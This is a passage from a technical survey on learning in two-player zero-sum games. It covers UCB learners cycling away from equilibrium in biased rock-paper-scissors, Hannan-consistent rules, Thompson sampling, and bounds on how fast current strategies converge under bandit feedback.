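The number of actions matters less if the learner uses the relationships between payoffs. In Diagonal, the payoff depends only on how many ones each player has in their string. With $n=7$, there are eight possible counts per player and therefore 64 pairs of counts. A learner that used this structure could pool the data from all cells with the same pair and would average 47 observations per pair after 3,000 rounds. A learner that treats the 16,384 cells as unrelated has less than one observation for every five cells.

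Li and colleagues express this through the maximum information gain $\gamma_T$, which measures how much the players could learn about the payoffs in $T$ rounds. The regret of their optimistic methods with Hedge is of order

$$\sqrt{T\ln m}+\sqrt{\gamma_T\,T\ln(mT)} .$$

For a table of unrelated payoffs, $\gamma_T$ grows with the number of cells. If the payoffs instead follow a squared exponential kernel, under which actions with similar features have similar payoffs, $\gamma_T$ is only of order $(\ln T)^{D+1}$, where $D$ is the number of numerical features. The bound then grows only logarithmically with the number of actions.

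A test of this used a simulated road network with 528 players, each choosing among up to five routes. There are too many combinations of the other players' routes to treat each as a separate column, but a player's travel time depends on how full each road is. Using this structure, regret matching with optimistic draws reached the target regret in 8% of the rounds that Exp3 needed and 73% of the rounds that regret matching with upper confidence bounds needed. Most of the saving over Exp3 therefore came from using the opponents' actions and the structure of the payoffs, and much less from the choice between sampling and confidence bounds. The game is not zero-sum, and the test measured regret and congestion, not distance from equilibrium.

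## Learners that track only their own payoffs in zero-sum games

When two naive UCB learners that see only their own actions and payoffs play each other, their action frequencies can settle far from equilibrium, even in a 3×3 game without noise. Most of the evidence comes from programs that play board and card games.

### UCB in tree search

UCT ("UCB applied to trees") is a method of choosing moves in games with many steps. The program simulates the game many times from the current position. At each position in a simulation, it treats the available moves as the arms of a bandit and picks one with a UCB rule. When the simulated game ends, the program credits the result to every move along the way. If both players move at the same time, each player has a separate bandit at each position, which tracks only that player's own moves. A game with a single simultaneous move is a matrix game, and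 UCT then amounts to two naive UCB learners playing each other.

UCT uses UCB1's index with an adjustable bonus, $C\sqrt{\ln t/n_i}$, where a larger $C$ means more exploration. For payoffs between 0 and 100, UCB1 corresponds to $C\approx141$. After the simulations, the program can use how often it chose each move as a mixed strategy. This is the learner's average strategy, so for this purpose only the average strategies need to approach equilibrium.

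UCT did well in practice. CadiaPlayer, which used it for simultaneous moves, was the top-ranked program in the General Game Playing competition from 2007 to 2009 and in 2012. Programs in this competition receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it. However, *Comparing UCT versus CFR in Simultaneous Games* (Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, 2009) gave a simple game in which UCT does not find the equilibrium.

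### Biased rock-paper-scissors

The game has the usual winners and losers, but the size of a win depends on the actions. With the actions in the order rock, paper, scissors, the row player receives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}50&25&100\\75&50&45\\0&55&50\end{pmatrix}$$

and the column player receives 100 minus that amount. Subtracting 50 from every payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing anything strategic. Rock gains a lot against scissors, while scissors gains very little against paper. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.0625, 0.625 and 0.3125. Every action then earns 50, the value of the game.

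Two UCB learners with the same $C$ can instead end up playing each action a third of the time. In *Simultaneous Move Games in General Game Playing*, Shafiei Khadem (2010) traces how this happens with $C=40$. The players first try each of the nine pairs of actions once. Because the game is symmetric, both players then have the same averages and counts, and they choose the same action in every later round.

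| Rounds played | Average payoff of rock, paper, scissors | Plays of each | Next action of both players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 58.33, 56.67, 35.00 | 3, 3, 3 | rock |
| 10 | 56.25, 56.67, 35.00 | 4, 3, 3 | paper |
| 11 | 56.25, 55.00, 35.00 | 4, 4, 3 | rock |
| 23 | 52.50, 52.00, 35.00 | 10, 10, 3 | scissors |
| 24 | 52.50, 52.00, 38.75 | 10, 10, 4 | rock |

From round 10 on, every round is a tie and pays 50, so the averages approach 50 regardless of the other payoffs in the table. After $n$ plays, rock's average is $50+25/n$, paper's is $50+20/n$ and scissors' is $50-45/n$. These differences shrink like $1/n$, while the bonuses shrink only like $\sqrt{\ln t/n}$, so in the long run the choice of action depends mainly on the bonuses, which are largest for the action played least. After a million rounds, rock has been played only about 540 more times than scissors, out of roughly 333,000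 plays each.

The players don't need to start with all nine pairs. In a run that Shafiei and colleagues list with $C=100$, the two players have the same statistics after 26 rounds, and from then on they again make identical choices. In those 26 rounds, each player has played rock against the other's paper five times, rock against scissors twice, and paper against scissors twice.

An opponent can exploit the resulting mixture. Against a player who chooses each action independently with probability 1/3, rock earns

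$$\frac{50+25+100}{3}\approx58.3,$$

paper earns 56.7 and scissors earns 35. Shafiei and colleagues suggest that a deviating player should lean towards paper, but rock is slightly better. The duality gap of the two average strategies is 16.7 on the scale of 0 to 100. An opponent who could predict each action in the cycle would do better still, earning 76.7 per round on average, at least until the learner's averages began to change.

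### Equal averages without equilibrium

UCB tends to equalise the average payoffs of the actions it keeps playing. If one action's average stayed higher than another's, the shrinking bonuses would eventually stop making up the difference, and the learner would nearly abandon the worse action. Write $q(j\mid i)$ for the fraction of the row player's plays of $i$ in which the opponent chose $j$. If the learner keeps playing every action a positive fraction of the time, then in the long run

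$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,q(j\mid i)$$

is the same for every $i$.

If the players' choices are independent, $q(j\mid i)$ is the opponent's overall frequency of $j$. Equal averages then mean that every row earns the same against the opponent's average strategy. When this holds for both players, their average strategies form an equilibrium. But if the two players choose the same action as each other in every round, $q(j\mid i)$ is 1 for $j=i$ and 0 otherwise, and the averages are the diagonal entries of the table. In biased rock-paper-scissors these are all 50, so all three actions have the same average payoff and the learners play them equally often.

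In any symmetric zero-sum game, the diagonal entries all equal the value of the game. Two identical UCB learners in lockstep therefore end up playing all their actions equally often, even bad ones. Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games*, give the example

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row earns 1 more than the bottom row against either column, so the row player should never play bottom, and the column player should never play right. But if both players break ties in favour of the first action, they alternate between top-left and bottom-right forever, and both receive 0 in every round. Each player chooses a dominated action half the time, and their average strategies have a duality gap of 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the diagonal entries differ, and synchronised play can lead to cooperation.

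Learners that cycle through the three actions in lockstep play each one a third of the time, which matches the equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors only because that equilibrium happens to be uniform. Shafiei Khadem found matches in which UCT kept selecting identical actions for both players, and concluded that its success in this game can be due to luck.

Identical learners are not the only ones that fail. Shafiei and colleagues also ran biased rock-paper-scissors with $C=100$ for the first player and $C=50$ for the second. After about a million rounds, the frequencies were (0.07, 0.12, 0.81) for the first player and (0.03, 0.46, 0.51) for the second. Against the first player's mixture, always playing rock earns

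$$0.07\cdot50+0.12\cdot25+0.81\cdot100=87.5 .$$

Rock also earns 64 against the second player's mixture, so the duality gap is 51.5, about three times the gap for the even cycle.

Here, too, the players' actions must have been correlated. If they had been independent, the first player would have averaged about 64 with rock and 51 with scissors, and would have switched to rock. But it chose scissors over ten times as often as rock. At these counts, rock's bonus is only about one point larger than scissors', so for the two indices to be about equal, rock's recorded average must have been about one point lower. The learner must therefore have played rock mostly when the opponent's action gave rock a low payoff.

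### Why UCB's regret bound gives no protection

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out that UCB's guarantee of low regret in a bandit assumes that payoffs come from a fixed distribution. The guarantee therefore does not ensure that the average strategies of two UCB learners reach equilibrium.

In the lockstep cycle, each player earns 50 per round, while always playing rock would have earned 58.3. Each player's external regret therefore grows linearly in $T$, by about 8.3 per round. The two regrets sum to 16.7 per round, which equals the duality gap of the averages.

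Neither learner's data show this regret. Rock earned 50 whenever the learner chose it in the cycle, so the data look like those from a bandit with three identical arms. The learner missed gains in rounds when it chose something else. For example, rock would have earned 100 when both players chose scissors. In an ordinary bandit, an arm's average payoff is the same whether or not the learner chooses it, so the learner can use the observed average to estimate what the arm would have earned in other rounds. That estimate is unreliable in this cycle because the opponent's move changes along with the learner's.

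A hostile opponent who has seen the past rounds can predict UCB1's next action, except when actions tie for the highest index. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this opponent wins every round, and the learner earns $-T$ over $T$ rounds. The payoffs of rock, paper and scissors add up to zero in each round, so at least one of them would have earned a total of 0 or more if played throughout. The learner's external regret is therefore at least $T$.

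### Random tie-breaking

Bošanský and colleagues repeated the experiment with biased rock-paper-scissors for 100 million rounds. They compared deterministic UCT with a version that picks at random among actions whose indices lie within 0.01 of the highest. They measured error by the duality gap of the strategies the program would recommend.

The deterministic version ended with errors between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on $C$. Random tie-breaking reduced them to between 0.01 and 0.05. These figures are evidently not on the original payoff scale. If the payoffs ran from −1 to 1, the even cycle would have an error of 0.33, so the deterministic runs may have settled into worse patterns.

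This small change probably has a large effect because near-ties are common. Late in a run, one more play barely changes an action's index, so the indices are often within 0.01 of each other and the players often choose at random. Their choices are then less correlated, and each action's average payoff comes closer to what it earns against the opponent's overall mixture. In the 2×2 example, the players soon reach the off-diagonal cells, where top earns 1 and bottom loses 1, and they quickly learn to play top and left.

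Noisy payoffs should have a similar effect, because a payoff that is too high for one player is too low for the other, so the players' averages diverge. The lockstep cycle is therefore a counterexample for noiseless payoffs with deterministic tie-breaking, but it does not show that naive UCB stays as far from equilibrium when payoffs are noisy. In the run with different values of $C$, the choices were correlated even though the learners were not identical, which suggests that different statistics alone are not enough to prevent correlated choices.

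Even with random tie-breaking, UCT did not reach the exact equilibrium in this game, and it did worse in larger ones. Bošanský and colleagues tested it on Goofspiel, in which players bid cards from their hands to win prize cards. With five cards and payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its error was still above 0.35 after 500 seconds, or roughly 95 million simulations. In a pursuit game on a 4×4 grid, where two pursuers try to catch an evader within four moves, its lowest error was 1.16 out of a possible 2. UCT did better in a four-card version of Goofspiel that has a pure equilibrium, where it only has to find the right action and not the right probabilities.

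Shafiei and colleagues had earlier tested how much an opponent can gain from UCT's errors in five-card Goofspiel, scoring 100 for a win and 50 for a draw. A program that computed a best response to a model of UCT averaged 84.5 against UCT, while one that aimed for equilibrium averaged 50.6. But the best-response program depended entirely on its model, and it averaged 0.5 against an opponent that best-responded to it.

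### Rules with low regret against any opponent

A learning rule is Hannan consistent if its average external regret falls to zero or below in the long run, with probability 1, whatever the opponent does. The property is named after James Hannan, who studied it in 1957. A rule is $\varepsilon$-Hannan consistent if its average regret eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$, up to an arbitrarily small excess. Exp3 with a constant amount of exploration is $\varepsilon$-Hannan consistent, and so is regret matching with Exp3's importance weighting. Both rules need only the learner's own payoffs, so UCB's failure isn't caused by a lack of information about the opponent.

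*Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues, 2013) proves that when two $\varepsilon$-Hannan consistent players play a matrix game, neither could eventually gain more than about $4\varepsilon$ by deviating from their action frequencies. The duality gap of these frequencies equals the sum of the players' average regrets, which tightens the bound to $2\varepsilon$.

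In a game with several steps, the payoff of a move depends on how the players continue, which they are still learning. Lisý and colleagues work upwards from the last moves, where the players face ordinary matrix games and their average payoff comes within $\varepsilon$ of the value. One level up, the payoffs are therefore off by up to about $\varepsilon$, and learning adds another $\varepsilon$, so the possible error in the estimated values grows by $\varepsilon$ with each level. The proof requires that the players try every pair of moves infinitely often and that the average of the past results at each position is passed to the position above. Standard tree search passes up only the latest result.

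Kovařík and Lisý (2017), in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, construct a Hannan consistent rule that fails in standard tree search. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its average strategies converge to a pair from which some player could gain at least 1/5 by changing strategy. The construction coordinates the choices at different positions so that good moves receive bad results. This is possible because a position's statistics change only when the players visit it, so its next result stays the same until they return. As in the lockstep cycle, the timing of a move biases its recorded average, although here no player has any regret at any position.

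Reporting averages removes the bias, but it slowed learning in experiments. Kovařík and Lisý also prove that standard tree search converges if the results observed for each pair of moves are unbiased in the long run. They find in experiments that Exp3 and regret matching have this property, but do not prove it.

According to Bošanský and colleagues, in some games of depth $D$, no regret-minimising rule that explores with a constant probability $\gamma$ can get closer to equilibrium than $\gamma D$, because random moves late in the game distort the payoffs of earlier moves.

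When Bošanský and colleagues ran biased rock-paper-scissors, both Exp3 and regret matching reached strategies with low error, and less exploration led to a smaller final error. In five-card Goofspiel, Exp3 eventually came close to zero error but UCT did not, even though UCT ran about three and a half times as many simulations per second. Exp3 learned even more slowly in the pursuit game than in Goofspiel. Regret matching was faster than Exp3, but the version they tested keeps an average for every pair of actions, so it also uses the opponent's choices.

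### Naive Thompson sampling

Two naive Thompson samplers draw their samples independently, so they often choose different actions even when their data are identical. They therefore cannot fall into the lockstep cycle of the UCB learners. In the 2×2 example above, they would soon observe that top earns 1 against right and bottom loses 1 against left.

Whether learners that track only their own payoffs reach equilibrium in general appears to be an open question. Abe and colleagues analyse only Nash-TS, and their survey of related work lists no result for independent Thompson samplers that see only their own payoffs. Naive Thompson sampling's losses to a best-response opponent in the robust bandit problem are weak evidence of how it behaves in self-play.

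If both players' current strategies converge at all to fixed mixtures, those mixtures form an equilibrium. Each action's average approaches what it earns against the opponent's mixture, because the opponent's draws are independent of the learner's. The posteriors keep narrowing, so each learner eventually almost stops playing any action that earns less than another. Every action that remains in use is therefore a best response to the opponent's mixture, which is the condition for an equilibrium.

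These learners may not converge. At a mixed equilibrium, all the actions in the support have the same expected payoff, so a naive learner has no direct reason to prefer the equilibrium probabilities. The random errors in its average payoffs are about as large as the spread of its posterior draws, so its probabilities would keep wandering even if the opponent kept playing its equilibrium mixture. In self-play, the opponent's reactions might push the probabilities back toward equilibrium, but they might also make the two players circle it, as two copies of Exp3 do.

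The average strategies could still approach equilibrium in that case, provided that both players had low external regret. Naive Thompson sampling does not guarantee this against every opponent. Consider the game

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and an opponent who plays left for 10,000 rounds and then right for 50,000. The learner assumes a noise level of $\sigma=1/5$, but for simplicity let the payoffs be exact. During the first phase it tries the bottom row a few times and always receives 0. After three tries, a draw for bottom exceeds 1/2 with a probability of only about 0.0000075, so the next try takes about 134,000 rounds on average. In more than half of all runs, the learner therefore plays top until the end and earns about 30,000. Always playing bottom would have earned 50,000.

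With a longer horizon, the opponent can time the switch so that the loss is the same fraction of the horizon. Naive Thompson sampling's worst-case external regret is therefore proportional to $T$, whereas Exp3's grows only like $\sqrt T$. Two naive Thompson samplers may still have low regret against each other, but any proof that their averages reach equilibrium has to use how the other player actually behaves rather than a bound that holds for all opponents.

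The learner fails in this example because it sees only the payoff of the row it plays. If it saw the payoffs of both rows in every round, the average for bottom would pass 1/2 after 10,000 rounds of the second phase. The learner would then switch to bottom and finish with a total payoff of about 50,000, the same as always playing bottom.

*An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* (Terenin and Negrea, 2025) gives a positive result for full information, using a prior over the opponent's future behaviour instead of over a fixed mean for each action. In every round, the learner draws one possible sequence of payoffs for all the remaining rounds, adds it to the payoffs observed so far, and plays the action with the highest total. With $N$ actions, its external regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ against any opponent, which is the best possible rate.

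The average strategies of two such learners in a zero-sum game would therefore converge to equilibrium, but Terenin and Negrea's result does not cover bandit feedback.

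## How fast the strategies currently played can approach equilibrium

Low external regret guarantees only that the players' average strategies approach equilibrium. Players who rely on their strategies while still learning also need their current strategies to be good, which is harder to achieve. The best possible speed depends on what the players see. If they see each other's actions, the duality gap in round $t$ can shrink like $t^{-1/2}$, the same rate as for average strategies. If they see only their own payoffs, any bound on the gap that holds in every round can shrink no faster than about $t^{-1/4}$.

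### Why strategies circle while their averages converge

Suppose both players use exponential weights, the rule behind Hedge and Exp3, and see the exact expected payoff of each of their actions. With very small steps, their strategies follow

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln x_i=(Ay)_i-x^\top Ay,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln y_j=x^\top Ay-(x^\top A)_j ,$$

so an action gains probability while it does better than the player's current mixture. Let $(x^\star,y^\star)$ be a fully mixed equilibrium, and measure the distance from it by

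$$D=\sum_i x^\star_i\ln\frac{x^\star_i}{x_i}+\sum_j y^\star_j\ln\frac{y^\star_j}{y_j}.$$

When we differentiate $D$, the terms $x^\top Ay$ cancel and leave

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=x^\top Ay^\star-x^{\star\top}Ay=V-V=0 .$$

The players therefore circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Because $D$ is constant, no probability approaches zero, so each $\ln x_i$ stays bounded and its average rate of change tends to zero. Every row therefore has the same expected payoff against the column player's average strategy. The same holds for the columns, so the average strategies form an equilibrium.

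The behaviour can be worse with steps of ordinary size. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that many learning rules diverge from equilibrium or behave chaotically even in simple zero-sum games.

A common remedy is to add a small pull towards the uniform strategy. The strategies then spiral inward instead of circling, but they converge to the equilibrium of a slightly different game. Their duality gap in the true game is at most proportional to the strength of the pull, $\tau$. To remove this error, the players must weaken the pull over time, but a weaker pull slows convergence.

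### What players cannot learn from their own payoffs

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) gave the first rate for players who see only their own payoffs. Its method adds such a pull to exponential weights. With high probability, the gap is of order $t^{-1/8}$ in every round $t$, and in expectation it is of order $t^{-1/6}$. At the $t^{-1/8}$ rate, halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

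Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, proved that some slowdown is unavoidable. Their argument uses the games

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1/3+\varepsilon&2/3-\varepsilon\\2/3&1/3\end{pmatrix},$$

where each entry is the probability that the row player receives 1 instead of 0, and the players do not know the small number $\varepsilon$, which may be negative. The column player's equilibrium strategy is the even mixture for every $\varepsilon$. The row player should play top with probability $1/(2-6\varepsilon)$, so it needs to know $\varepsilon$.

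Against the even mixture, however, both rows earn exactly 1/2 whatever $\varepsilon$ is. If the column player chooses left with probability $1/2+\delta$, top earns

$$\frac12-\frac\delta3+2\delta\varepsilon .$$

The closer the column player gets to equilibrium, the less the row player's payoffs depend on $\varepsilon$. With $\delta=0.01$, the average payoff of top differs by only 0.0004 between $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=-0.01$. The row player needs about 1.6 million plays of top before the standard error is that small. A player who also saw which column was played could compare the payoffs cell by cell, where the difference is 0.02, and would need only about 560 plays.

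The rate follows from this. Suppose the players keep the gap below order $t^{-a}$ in every round. Then $\delta_t$ is also at most of order $t^{-a}$, and the evidence about $\varepsilon$ after $T$ rounds is of order

$$\sum_{t\le T}(\delta_t\varepsilon)^2\approx\varepsilon^2T^{1-2a}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than about $T^{-(1/2-a)}$, the row player cannot tell $\varepsilon$ from $-\varepsilon$, and in one of the two games the gap is of order $\varepsilon$. A gap of $T^{-a}$ is therefore possible only if $a \le 1/4$.

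If only the expected gap has to shrink as $t^{-a}$, the column player can deviate by a large amount in a fraction $t^{-a}$ of the rounds. This gives the row player more evidence for the same expected gap, and the limit becomes $a\le1/3$. Fiegel and colleagues prove that the expected gap can shrink no faster than $t^{-1/3}$ and the root-mean-square gap no faster than $t^{-1/4}$. As with the $\sqrt T$ bounds for regret, the hardest game changes with the number of rounds.

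Seeing the opponent's action also matters for Nash regret. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* contrasts its $(\ln T)^2$ upper bound with a lower bound of order $\sqrt T$ for learners who do not see the opponent's action. The lower bound holds even for a fixed, finite set of 2×2 games.

### Methods for players who see only their own payoffs

The simplest method that matches the lower bound separates learning from playing. In round $t$, both players explore with probability $t^{-1/3}$ by playing a round of Exp3-IX. Otherwise, they play the average of their past Exp3-IX strategies. After $t$ rounds they have explored about $t^{2/3}$ times, so the gap of the averages is of order $(t^{2/3})^{-1/2}=t^{-1/3}$, and exploration adds a term of the same order to the expected gap. But the players must share a random number to explore at the same time, and they still occasionally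 play poor strategies in late rounds.

Fiegel and colleagues also analyse a version of Exp3 with a constant pull of strength $\tau$ towards the uniform strategy. After $T$ rounds, its distance from the modified game's equilibrium is of order $1/(\tau\sqrt T)$, and modifying the game adds an error of order $\tau$. The two errors are of the same order when $\tau\approx T^{-1/4}$. With three actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound on the root-mean-square gap reaches 0.1 after about 94 million rounds, compared with about 9,100 for the average strategies of two Exp3 learners. The players must choose $T$ in advance, and the guarantee is good only near round $T$.

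Cai and colleagues take a different route, which turns any method with good average strategies into one with good current strategies. Each player runs a learning rule internally and plays the running average of the strategies it produces. The difficulty is that the internal rule needs to know how its actions would do against the opponent's internal strategy $y_t$, whereas the opponent plays the average $\bar y_t$. Since payoffs are linear,

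$$Ay_t=t\,A\bar y_t-(t-1)\,A\bar y_{t-1},$$

so a player who sees the expected payoffs of all its actions can recover the missing vector exactly. If rock earns 0.2 against the average of nine strategies and 0.1 against the average of ten, it earns $10\cdot0.1-9\cdot0.2=-0.8$ against the tenth. The internal rules therefore behave as if they were playing each other, and their averages are the strategies actually played.

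With bandit feedback, the players have to estimate these payoffs, and the subtraction magnifies estimation errors. In the example, errors of 0.01 in the two averages can produce an error of 0.19. The players therefore repeat the same strategies for about $k^4$ rounds in phase $k$, with a fraction $1/k$ of uniform exploration, so that even a rarely chosen action gets about $k^3$ observations. Its estimation error is then of order $k^{-3/2}$, which becomes $k^{-1/2}$ after the subtraction. The bound on the gap depends on the sum of the squared errors. Each square is of order $1/k$, so the sum grows only logarithmically with the number of phases, and the gap in phase $k$ is of order $1/k$, up to logarithms. Since $k$ phases take about $k^5$ rounds, the gap after $t$ rounds is of order $t^{-1/5}$, again up to logarithms.

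*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this reduction and reaches a rate of $t^{-1/4}$. However, it does not settle the matrix-game problem, because its players observe the expected payoff $x_t^\top Ay_t$ of their two mixed strategies instead of the payoff of one sampled cell.

Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, reach $t^{-1/4}$ in all rounds with high probability, without a shared random number or a known $T$. Like Exp3, their method divides the observed payoff by the action's probability, but it changes the strategy more cautiously. Let $\ell$ be the loss from the action just played, that is, 1 minus the payoff. Before normalisation and the pull towards uniform play, the two updates of its probability are

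$$x_i\to x_i\,e^{-\eta\ell/x_i}\quad\text{(Exp3)},\qquad x_i\to\frac{x_i}{1+\eta\ell}\quad\text{(log-barrier)}.$$

With $x_i=0.01$, $\eta=0.05$ and $\ell=1$, Exp3 divides the probability by 148, while the log-barrier method divides it by 1.05. The log-barrier method is named after its penalty $-\sum_i\ln x_i$, which grows without limit as a probability approaches zero.

The step size falls like $t^{-3/4}$ and the pull like $t^{-1/4}$. Earlier proofs followed the distance to the modified game's equilibrium, which moves as the pull weakens. The new proof follows a quantity $U_t$ that measures how strongly the players' incentives, including the pull, still push them to change. Apart from random fluctuations, it satisfies

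$$U_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)U_t+O(t^{-3/2}),$$

so it shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$, and the gap shrinks like its square root. The proof does not work out the constants. Zhang derives from it a bound of order $d^2t^{-1/4}$ for $d$ actions per player, so the number of rounds needed for a given gap grows like $d^8$.

### What seeing the opponent's action makes possible

When both actions are visible, the players can estimate each cell directly even though the opponent mixes, but they still have to visit the cells. If they mix the equilibrium of the estimated table with a fraction $\epsilon$ of uniform play, a neglected cell is visited with probability $\epsilon^2/d^2$ per round, so the error in its estimate is about $d/(\epsilon\sqrt t)$ after $t$ rounds. The uniform play also adds order $\epsilon$ to the gap. Choosing $\epsilon$ to balance these two terms gives a gap of order $\sqrt d\,t^{-1/4}$,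 which shrinks no faster in $t$ than the gap of the log-barrier method without observed actions.

Bandit algorithms can explore more cheaply by eliminating actions that look bad and exploring only among the rest. Hait and colleagues show why this fails in games, using a table equivalent to

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\-1&0&\varepsilon\\0&-\varepsilon&0\end{pmatrix}$$

with a small $\varepsilon>0$. The bottom-right cell has a duality gap of $2\varepsilon$, but to find that out the players must visit one of the two cells that contain $\varepsilon$. Each of those has a gap of $1+\varepsilon$. Players who eliminate these bad pairs early can never tell how good the bottom-right cell is.

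Their own algorithm, PMO-LB, uses the log-barrier to control how much the players explore each action. In each epoch, they play the equilibrium of

$$x^\top\hat Ay+\gamma\sum_i\ln x_i-\gamma\sum_j\ln y_j ,$$

where $\hat A$ contains the averages from the previous epoch. At this equilibrium, $(\hat Ay)_i+\gamma/x_i$ is the same for every row. Averaging over the rows with weights $x_i$ gives

$$(\hat Ay)_i-x^\top\hat Ay=d\gamma-\frac{\gamma}{x_i}.$$

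A row with a low probability must therefore look much worse than the current mixture. It also has few observations, so its estimate is off by about $c/\sqrt{nx_i}$ in an epoch of $n$ rounds. But the apparent shortfall grows faster than the error as $x_i$ shrinks:

$$-\frac{\gamma}{x_i}+\frac{c}{\sqrt{nx_i}}\;\le\;\frac{c^2}{4\gamma n}.$$

With $\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, no row or column can be better than the current mixture by more than order $1/\sqrt n$, however rarely the players choose it. The full proof also allows for probabilities that change between epochs, and shows that none grows by more than a factor of $16d$. The final bound is of order $d^2/\sqrt t$. It holds in all rounds with high probability, for every game, including those with several equilibria.

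PMO-LB had smaller gaps than five other methods in two security games, with 61×21 and 39×35 actions and 10 million rounds. Only one of the five, the mixture with uniform play, also used the opponent's actions, so most of the comparison shows the benefit of that information rather than of the log-barrier. The theoretical constants are also so large that, with three actions and 95% confidence, the bound $2d\gamma$ on the gap in the estimated game falls below 0.1 only after about four billion rounds.

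Zhang's algorithm improves the dependence on $d$. Like the reduction of Cai and colleagues, it plays an average of internal strategies, but it doesn't need to subtract successive averages because the learner sees the opponent's action. Suppose the opponent's internal strategy plays rock with probability 0.6 and its actual strategy plays rock with probability 0.4. When the learner sees the opponent play rock, it multiplies the payoff estimate by $0.6/0.4=1.5$ to correct for the difference between the two strategies. Both players can compute this factor from the data they share.

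These factors can become large, so the algorithm takes smaller steps in rounds where the internal and actual strategies differ a lot. It works in phases, each starting from a strategy pair with a gap of at most $e$. That pair keeps enough weight in the average to hold the gap below $5e/4$ throughout the phase, and by the end the gap is at most $e/2$. A phase takes about $d/e^2$ rounds, so the gap shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{d/t}$. No method can do better in the worst case, up to logarithms, because a game with identical columns is an ordinary bandit with $d$ arms. The constants are again impractical. With three actions and 95% confidence, the first phase lasts at least 8.7 million rounds.

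The table lists the guarantees that hold with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Sees opponent's action | Gap in round $t$ | Factor in rounds to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method (2023) | No | $\sqrt d\,t^{-1/8}$ | 256 |
| Average-to-current reduction | No | $d^{1/5}t^{-1/5}$ | 32 |
| Log-barrier descent | No | $d^2t^{-1/4}$ | 16 |
| Estimated equilibrium with uniform play | Yes | $\sqrt d\,t^{-1/4}$ | 16 |
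| PMO-LB | Yes | $d^2t^{-1/2}$ | 4 |
| Zhang's averaging method | Yes | $\sqrt d\,t^{-1/2}$ | 4 |

### Faster learning when the equilibrium is pure

Some games are easier than these worst-case rates suggest. Tsallis-INF is a bandit algorithm that uses only the learner's own payoffs and chooses action $i$ with probability

$$x_i=\frac{4t}{(L_i-\lambda)^2},$$

where $L_i$ is the action's estimated total loss and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If action $i$ loses $\Delta_i$ more per round than the best action, $L_i-\lambda$ grows like $\Delta_it$, so $x_i$ falls like $4/(\Delta_i^2t)$. The learner therefore plays it about $4\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ times, which is logarithmic, as for UCB1. Unlike UCB1, Tsallis-INF also has external regret of order $\sqrt{mT}$ against any opponent.

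Ito and colleagues prove that the logarithmic rate survives in self-play if the game has a unique pure equilibrium. Let $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta'_j$ be the players' losses from deviating alone from that equilibrium. When we add the two players' regrets against their equilibrium actions, the actual payoffs cancel and the sum is

$$S=\mathbb E\sum_{t\le T}\Big(\sum_i\Delta_i\,x_{t,i}+\sum_j\Delta'_j\,y_{t,j}\Big).$$

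The right-hand side has fixed coefficients even though both players' strategies move. The regret bound of Tsallis-INF limits $S$ to a sum of terms $C\sqrt{x_{t,i}/t}$ over the non-equilibrium actions of both players, and each of these terms satisfies

$$C\sqrt{\frac{x_{t,i}}{t}}\le\frac{\Delta_i\,x_{t,i}}2+\frac{C^2}{2\Delta_i\,t}.$$

The first parts add up to $S/2$ and the second to a multiple of $\ln T$, so $S$ itself is logarithmic.

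The current strategies also converge, and the expected square root of the duality gap is of order $\ln t/\sqrt t$. In any given late round, the gap is therefore at most of order $(\ln t)^2/t$ with any fixed probability below 1. This rate is faster than $t^{-1/3}$ but does not contradict the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues, which concerns games with mixed equilibria. The constants also grow as the payoff differences shrink.

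Mixed equilibria that are nearly pure can also be easier to learn. Ito and colleagues tested the game with rows $(0,3\varepsilon)$ and $(1-\varepsilon,2\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$. The regret of Tsallis-INF grew at close to the predicted rate of $T^{1/3}$, whereas the general bounds are of order $\sqrt T$ for Exp3 and $T$ for UCB1.

### Where matrix UCB and Nash-TS stand

Matrix UCB cannot guarantee a small gap in every round, even in a game with a single column. Suppose two rows have payoffs of exactly 1 and 0.5, and $T$ is a million. After 225 visits to the worse row, its inflated payoff is 1.0079. The better row's inflated payoff falls below that only after about 937,000 visits. The learner then plays the worse row again near the end of the run, with a duality gap of 0.5.

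In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that optimistic algorithms for ordinary bandits cannot achieve near-optimal guarantees for every round. In UCB1, while an arm goes unplayed, its bonus grows with $\ln t$, so the learner plays every bad arm infinitely often.

Bai and Jin's method makes the same choices as matrix UCB in the one-column example, so its bound on the cumulative duality gap does not rule out such rounds either. The bound does imply that the strategies played in a randomly chosen round have an expected duality gap of order $T^{-1/2}$. This has not been proved for matrix UCB, since its self-play guarantee concerns payoffs. No theorem appears to give a rate for matrix UCB's current strategies, although they approached the uniform mixture in rock-paper-scissors experiments.

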